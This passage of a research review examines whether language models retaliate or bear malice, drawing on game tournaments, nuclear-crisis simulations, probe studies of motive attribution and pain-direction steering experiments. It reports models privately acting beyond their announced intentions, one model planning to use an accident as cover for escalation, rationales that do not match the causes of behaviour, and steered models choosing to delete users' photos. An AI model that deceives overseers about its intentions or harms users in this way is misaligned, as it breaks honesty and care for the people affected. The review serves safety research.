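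| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending each round | 15.5% | 3.4% | not entered |
| 25% chance of ending each round | 18.5% | 1.7% | not entered |
| 10% chance, with a random player always present | 23.4% | 11.0% | not entered |
| 10% chance, mostly language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

After mutual cooperation, all three cooperated at least 98% of the time in these tournaments, so they clearly retaliated. The two models that played both with and without a constant random player forgave more often when it was present. This may be because a defection was then more likely to be noise, but the different mixtures of opponents could also explain it.

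In one rationale, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once. It reasoned that, with a 25% chance of the game ending, it should defect to maximise its short-term points. The prompt had told every model to maximise its total score, so a model that explains itself in terms of points may be repeating its instructions rather than calculating.

The rationales also reveal less about revenge than their number suggests. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label a tenth of them for mentions of the game's likely length and for attempts to work out the opponent's strategy, but not for anger or a wish to punish. Their phrase "sense of grievance" describes Gemini's pattern of moves. The two labelling models disagreed on about 13% of the labels for opponent modelling, mostly because one applied the label only to rationales with a definite theory about the opponent,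 while the other applied it to any mention of past moves. Labels for vengefulness would probably be even harder to agree on.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' reasoning influenced their moves. In games with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated 62.5% of the time when its rationale mentioned the time horizon and 81.6% when it did not. Across the tournaments, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo together cooperated more when their rationales mentioned the horizon, 91.0% of the time compared with 83.7%. But the opponent's earlier moves could have affected both the rationale and the decision. A better test would be to edit the rationale, keep the game history the same, and see whether the model's move changes.

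### Retaliation in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Across all the games, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

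Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. When the models explained why they were responding in kind, they wrote about credibility and military advantage. In a game against itself, Claude chose a major nuclear campaign after its opponent moved to nuclear posturing. It wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". GPT-5.2 described a set of nuclear strikes as a "matching move" to force its opponent to halt. None of the explanations Payne quotes for matching an opponent's escalation expresses a wish to make the opponent suffer. However, Payne selected them to illustrate theories of strategy, so other motives may be missing.

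Some of these reasons also came from the scenarios. Payne told the models that one leader was unpredictable. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, and Claude wrote much the same in the same role. Payne treats calculated unpredictability as characteristic of Gemini, but Claude's similar statement suggests that some of it came from the role.

Some nuclear strikes came on the last turn, when they could no longer deter anyone. They still were not spite, because a successful strike could win the game, and reward is enough to explain a last-turn attack by a player that would otherwise lose. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline, and it won 75% of those games and none of the others.

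Researchers could also adapt the simulation to test whether models forgive accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and at least one such accident occurred in 86% of games. The game notified only the model whose action had changed, so the victim had no reason to treat the accident differently from a deliberate action. If the game also notified a random half of the victims, researchers could compare their responses with those of the others. An apology from the other player would be less reliable than a notice from the game, because models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

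### Do the written reasons match the causes?

In Payne's crises, the models' public statements were poor evidence of what they would do. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. But at middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. The models' private reasoning did not always guide their choices either. Claude once wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

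A written reason is better evidence of intent if the behaviour changes when the reason no longer applies. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and hinted at the word. Once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana". The same check would work for retaliation. If a model writes that it is attacking to deter future attacks, the experimenter can announce that this is the final round. If the model still attacks, to its own disadvantage, it probably has some other reason.

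*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) cites several studies in which the reasons a model gave did not match the factors that drove its answer. The paper's own experiment tested how models judge other people's motives. Simulated respondents read about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. They then rated how much various motives explained Bauer's actions. In every version of the story, Google's Gemma 4 12B attributed less intent to harm the colleague than human respondents did. Four Claude models did the same when Bauer reported the fraud.

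Low ratings could mean that the model detects malice but has learned not to mention it. To test this, Wu and Shi trained linear probes on Gemma's internal activity, using short texts that stated a person's motive. A linear probe is a simple program that estimates from a network's activity how strongly the network represents something. Wu and Shi then put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive. The table shows the results when Bauer reported the fraud within the clinic.

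| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The small differences between Gemma's reports and the probe readings for intent to harm and self-interest were within the margin of error. The probe found little sign of a suspicion of malice in the network, so Gemma does not seem to have been hiding one. The probe could detect malice when the story mentioned it, since its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when Bauer was described as wanting to harm the colleague. By contrast, Gemma reported much more duty and concern for others than the probes found.

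In a related test, people and Gemma gave open-ended answers about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. People mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their explanations, while Gemma did so in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a wish in 55% to 93% of its answers. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, the figure was 7% or less.

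A language model used to label the motives behind retaliation may therefore miss malice that nobody has stated. It may also be quick to infer malice when the transcript contains a betrayal, since a betrayal gives a player the kind of grudge that changed Gemma's answers. These results do not show that models conceal their own malice, because the models were judging someone else's motives.

### Measuring a response to harm

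Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain in 25 models with publicly available weights and 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed 200 sentences. Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and the other half, the controls, described things that are easy to confuse with pain, such as fear. They subtracted the average activity for the controls from the average for pain, and removed patterns that already varied widely among the controls. This gave a direction, a pattern of activity that is stronger for pain. Among sentences in everyday wording, the pain sentence scored higher on this direction than the control in 91% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model, even for sentences they had not used to find the direction.

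The researchers then measured this direction in 420 conversations. The average score was 0.43 standard deviations above each model's mean when the user mistreated or threatened the model, 0.35 below it in neutral conversations and 0.60 below it when the user was suffering. When the researchers rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, the gap between these scores and those in neutral conversations shrank by about half. The score therefore depends partly on who is being insulted, as well as on unpleasant words.

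Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether the representation affects behaviour by adding the pain direction to the activity of three Qwen 2.5 models, a technique called steering. They had first trained these models to stop automatically denying that they have feelings. The models then chose between two buttons. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the harmful button when steered in the pain direction, when not steered, and when steered equally strongly in a random direction.

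| Harmful option and alternative | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete another model's weights, or do nothing | 0% | 21% | 58% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 94% |

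Steering seems to have disrupted the model's usual avoidance of harm. The steered model harmed itself as often as the user, and often harmed another model that had done nothing to it, so this was not retaliation. Its choices are also not clear evidence that it preferred harm, because when the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Its accuracy on factual questions did not change. The disruption seems limited to a narrow range of steering strengths, since most choices stayed close to normal at half the strength.

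Tagliabue and colleagues tested retaliation only indirectly, by offering the model the harmful button after conversations in which the user had insulted, dismissed or gaslit it. They did not use steering in these trials. The pain direction was active in these conversations, but the model never chose to delete the user's photos in 560 first choices. It might have chosen a milder harm, but they did not offer one. A proper test would let the model harm the person who had mistreated it, harm a bystander or do nothing. If steering mainly increased harm to the person responsible, that would link the pain direction to retaliation.

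### Representing harm, aiming at it and feeling angry

A program can, like Cicero, represent harm to an opponent without aiming to cause it. A probe that detects an opponent's expected loss in a language model would show only that the information is present. The model might be using it to predict the opponent's next move, or not using it at all.

An experimenter could test whether the model aims at the traitor's loss by changing its internal estimate of that loss. Suppose the network represents both its own expected score and the traitor's expected loss. The experimenter sets the expected loss to zero and leaves the expected score unchanged. If the model then stops attacking, and an equally strong change in a random direction has no similar effect, the expected loss was contributing to its choice. This test would apply Ward and colleagues' idea inside the network and would not rely on what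 the model writes. Researchers would need to find representations they can change separately, which may be difficult, since steering Gemma towards one motive also shifted its ratings of the others.

Anger is separate from intent to harm, since a Sanctioning agent aims to harm without being angry, and a person can be angry without trying to hurt anyone. Attacks alone would not be enough evidence of an anger-like state in a model. Such a state should arise after an offence, last for some time, and also affect other behaviour, such as how the model treats bystanders or how carefully it plans.

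Tagliabue and colleagues measured a direction for negative emotion, using mainly sentences about anger and disgust, but only as a comparison for pain. Its average score was slightly higher when the user was suffering (+0.29) than when the user mistreated the model (+0.23), so it may largely track the mood of the conversation. Even a purer measure of anger would not show whose anger it was. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this problem for pain, where the signal could belong to the network, the assistant character, another role in the conversation or whoever speaks next. They also have not shown that the models consciously feel anything.
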